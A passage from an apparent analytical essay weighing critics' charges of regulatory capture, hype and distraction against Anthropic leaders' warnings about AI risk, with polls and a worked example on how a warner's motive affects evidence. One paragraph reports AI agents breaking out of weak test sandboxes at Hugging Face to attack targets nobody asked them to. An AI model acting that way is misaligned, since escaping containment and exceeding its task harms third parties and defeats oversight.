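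David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Rules can protect a large company from smaller competitors because complying often costs every company a similar amount. Suppose a law costs each developer $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year at the time, so the law would cost it about 0.07% of its revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would pay 10%.

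Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, an investor, also defended the company. Amodei answered more fully in a statement that month, pointing out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups worked with Anthropic, so harming them would make no sense.

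With the exemption, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, about 14 times Anthropic's share, but a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents probably costs much less than $5 million. Amodei's point about customers holds for start-ups that build on Claude, but it doesn't help a start-up that wants to train a competing model.

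### Open models, and whom the rules would bind

A more serious version of the capture charge concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun wrote in November 2026 that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports a related accusation from 2025, when Huang, then head of Nvidia, claimed that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.

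Anthropic replied that it had never said only Anthropic could build safe AI. Fortune (2025) describes an emotional podcast interview that July in which Amodei denied wanting to control the industry and was angry that people called him a "doomer". A year later he said he did not want to ban open-weight models. According to Capital Brief, he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

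The same rules could still affect companies differently. Amodei's June 2026 plan would let the government reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic can withdraw Claude from its customers, but nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. A cautious regulator might therefore demand much more evidence before allowing an open release. That demand would reflect a real difference in risk, which Amodei described to Congress in 2023, but it would also help a company that sells closed models. The same is true of the crackdown he wants on distillation, which would make it harder for rivals to build cheap imitations of Claude.

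His proposals have become harder to explain as regulatory capture. A law based on his November outline would let the government block Anthropic's training runs and would slow the company's use of new models in research. These restrictions would burden Anthropic, but the company could still benefit from them, because limits on speed tend to favor whoever is already ahead.

Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this not to regulation but to scaling laws, which favour whoever has the most computing power. In August he supported a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a regulator could draw on the industry's expertise, but it would need strong protection against the industry's influence.

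Huang told policymakers in July 2026 that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", and he called the feared future "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Huang had interests of his own, since Nvidia supplies Anthropic and the export controls that Amodei supports limit Nvidia's sales to China.

### "Language models won't get there"

LeCun and Marcus also make a technical objection that has nothing to do with Anthropic's motives. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. These systems learn how the world behaves and use that knowledge to predict what will happen next.

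METR's time horizons and the autumn's mathematical results show no sign of the levelling off we would expect if this objection were right. LeCun could still be right that language models will never understand the physical world as well as a small child does. But neither that nor a robot's inability to load a dishwasher would refute Amodei's forecast, because he defines powerful AI by what it can do through a computer and allows that its design may differ from that of today's language models.

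LeCun also has "zero concerns" about the break-in at Hugging Face. He says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments that should contain a model during tests. He is right that better containment would probably have prevented the attack, but the attack also required agents that would exploit a weak sandbox. His description of the agents is less convincing, because according to Amodei they attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

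Marcus disputes when superintelligence will arrive more than whether it will. He wrote in September that machines were not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) complained mainly that models were unreliable, customers saw little return and profits remained elusive. He accepts that models may be improving, but doubts they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This is a reasonable worry about the companies but weaker evidence about the technology, since railways kept running after many of the firms that built them went bankrupt.

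His best argument is about extinction. He says that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation. This is a good reason to doubt Hubinger's figure of over 10%. It is a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's 25%, which covered things going "really, really badly" and so could include disasters that most people survive.

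Clark answers sceptics from his own experience. He says he is sceptical by temperament, but a decade of watching larger models gain startling new abilities has gradually overcome his doubts, and he sees no technical obstacle ahead. His testimony is useful, though he spent that decade at the companies where building larger models worked best.

### Attention taken from present harms

Jacobin's other complaint is that the fantasy of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing. Marcus agrees and says the constant focus on the end of the world has made the situation worse.

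Anthropic's leaders have long argued that current problems and long-term risks from AI overlap. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), Amodei said that the most valuable safety research would also help with current problems. His most famous warning is about employment rather than extinction. In the speech that annoyed Sacks, Clark told people who were anxious about jobs, child safety or mental health to "force us" to share data on these subjects.

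The charge has more force against Amodei's plan for mandatory tests. He wanted the government's power under the plan to cover only four severe risks. Testers would have no authority over a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager or a data centre that raises local electricity bills. Other laws could deal with these problems, and narrow powers are harder to abuse. But lawmakers have limited time, and if they spend it on frontier testing, they will probably do less about chatbots.

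The incidents of 2026 have made the distinction between present harms and future risks less clear. When AI agents break into a real company, they harm it, and researchers also learn something about future systems.

### Building what they warn about

Other critics think Anthropic's leaders understate the danger, or describe it accurately but keep building AI despite it. Coxon made both complaints when he resigned. Sacks mocked companies that warn about self-improving AI and race ahead anyway. Several safety writers found Amodei's January essay too calm for its subject.

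The journalist Derek Thompson raised the charge with Clark in a question about nuclear weapons. In January Amodei had said that allowing exports of advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson pointed out that the United States doesn't let private companies build nuclear weapons, and asked why it should let them build AI for profit. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories.

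This explains why banning AI outright would mean giving up so much, but not why a private company should be in charge of making it. If a car maker discovered that its production line also turned out warheads, the government would surely take over the line, however good the cars were.

Anthropic usually defends itself by arguing that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. The strongest evidence against the company is that it dropped its promise to pause training, but it also delayed its next model without waiting for competitors, which counts in its favour.

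### Warnings from before Anthropic existed

Amodei took the danger from AI seriously long before he had a company to promote. In October 2013, as a biophysics researcher at Stanford, he debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites the debate as proof that Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity before he worked in technology.

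Amodei appears fairly relaxed in the summary by MIRI (2014). Yudkowsky described an AI that tries to maximize the number of smiling faces and so covers the universe with them, and Amodei thought this kind of failure implausible. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, another participant says that he and Amodei often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. Amodei already thought, much as he does now, that the subject was important but that the pessimists were mistaken.

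By 2017 Amodei was doing safety research at OpenAI, then a non-profit. He told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk" and thought a good outcome might well be the most probable. He compared safety work to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue. He also said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI".

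Alexander, citing The New Yorker, adds that Amodei hired a policy adviser that year who suggested a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. The coalition would eventually have worked with an international body. This proposal closely resembles the second and third steps of the plan Amodei published in 2026.

The early record is good evidence that he sincerely believed in the risk, but much weaker support for his dates. His best-known dated forecasts begin in August 2023, when Anthropic was already selling Claude, and investors have more reason to care when powerful AI arrives than whether it is dangerous in principle.

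### Private words and outside experts

If Amodei and his colleagues were exaggerating for effect, they should be calmer in private. Coxon says that executives instead soften their language for the press. Clark recalls phoning Amodei at odd hours to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right, though Clark told that story in public. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at Anthropic, other AI companies and a British government institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared the consequences of their work. LeCun calls this "paranoia", which implies that the fear is sincere.

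In August 2026, Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was more striking than its public wording, which is evidence against the charge of hype. Its orders for computing power are evidence for the charge, since they were smaller than one would expect from a company that fully trusted its earliest forecast dates for powerful AI.

People with no AI product to sell are worried too. Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. So the companies didn't invent the fear. But Alexander goes too far when he calls the regulatory capture story "clearly false", because a person can sincerely fear AI and still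 prefer rules that suit their company.

### What the stance has cost and gained

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The administration blacklisted the company within two days. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS that "we are patriotic Americans" and that crossing his red lines would be contrary to American values.

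The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September. Another court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth $200 million over two years. That is $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the company's revenue at its late 2026 rate. The designation could cost much more if other government suppliers avoid Claude. Anthropic also says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Both decisions match fears about surveillance and autocracy that Amodei has expressed in public, so they are evidence that he means what he says about misuse, but not about whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027.

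The gains have been far larger, though it isn't clear how much the warnings contributed. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the company had become the world's fourth most valuable private company. Its share sale a year later set a record. A reputation for caution probably helps Anthropic recruit researchers and reassure business customers. But customers pay mostly for a model that writes good code, and they would presumably still pay for it without Amodei's warnings about extinction.

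### What the public makes of it

Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular", and critics such as LeCun blame the people who warn about its dangers. In August Amodei agreed that the public's view was negative but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He wrote that people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" and would just find an advertisement about curing cancer deceptive.

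Polls partly support him. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose sharply from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was about 50% in 2025. Most of the change therefore came before Amodei warned about office jobs in May 2025. It did follow the release of ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause, so other people's warnings may have contributed.

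Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world". He thought that only results would restore trust and that honesty about the risks would do no harm in the meantime.

### Why motive and accuracy are separate questions

Most of these arguments concern the motives of Anthropic's leaders, which don't settle whether their forecasts are accurate. A self-interested forecast can still be right. Amodei was probably sincere when he forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months, but the forecast was wrong.

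A motive does affect how much weight a forecast deserves. The useful quantity is

weight of a warning = chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of one to nine. A disinterested expert would warn you 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A warning is then nine times as likely if the danger is real, so it should make the odds even and raise your estimate to 50%. If the expert profits from warnings and would give one 60% of the time even without a danger, a warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and your estimate should rise only to about 14%. If the expert would warn you whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 10%.

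Proof of a selfish motive can justify ignoring a warning, but it can't by itself make the danger less likely than you thought before hearing the warning. The same reasoning applies to the critics, who also have a stake in the debate. Huang sold chips, LeCun is building an alternative to language models, and Marcus has predicted trouble for generative AI since 2023. It makes more sense to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, such as METR's tests.

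### How the autumn of 2026 moved the critics

Marcus shifted most on whether the companies were sincere. After Coxon resigned and Hubinger backed him, Marcus wrote that there was good reason to believe at least some companies meant what they said, and that he was terrified they carried on anyway. Later that month he said self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). He and Amodei therefore both want binding rules, though they disagree about how close the danger is.

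The Trump administration also shifted slightly, from resisting new oversight to a voluntary accord, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. LeCun did not change his view. In late November, after months of incidents and AI-assisted proofs, he called Amodei's position "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic.

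Marcus's doubts about the business grew. On 16 November, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) pointed to falling technology shares and wrote that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. Anthropic's shares began trading three days later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Investors had evidently not given up on the industry, though one record share sale doesn't prove that it will ever earn back what it has spent.
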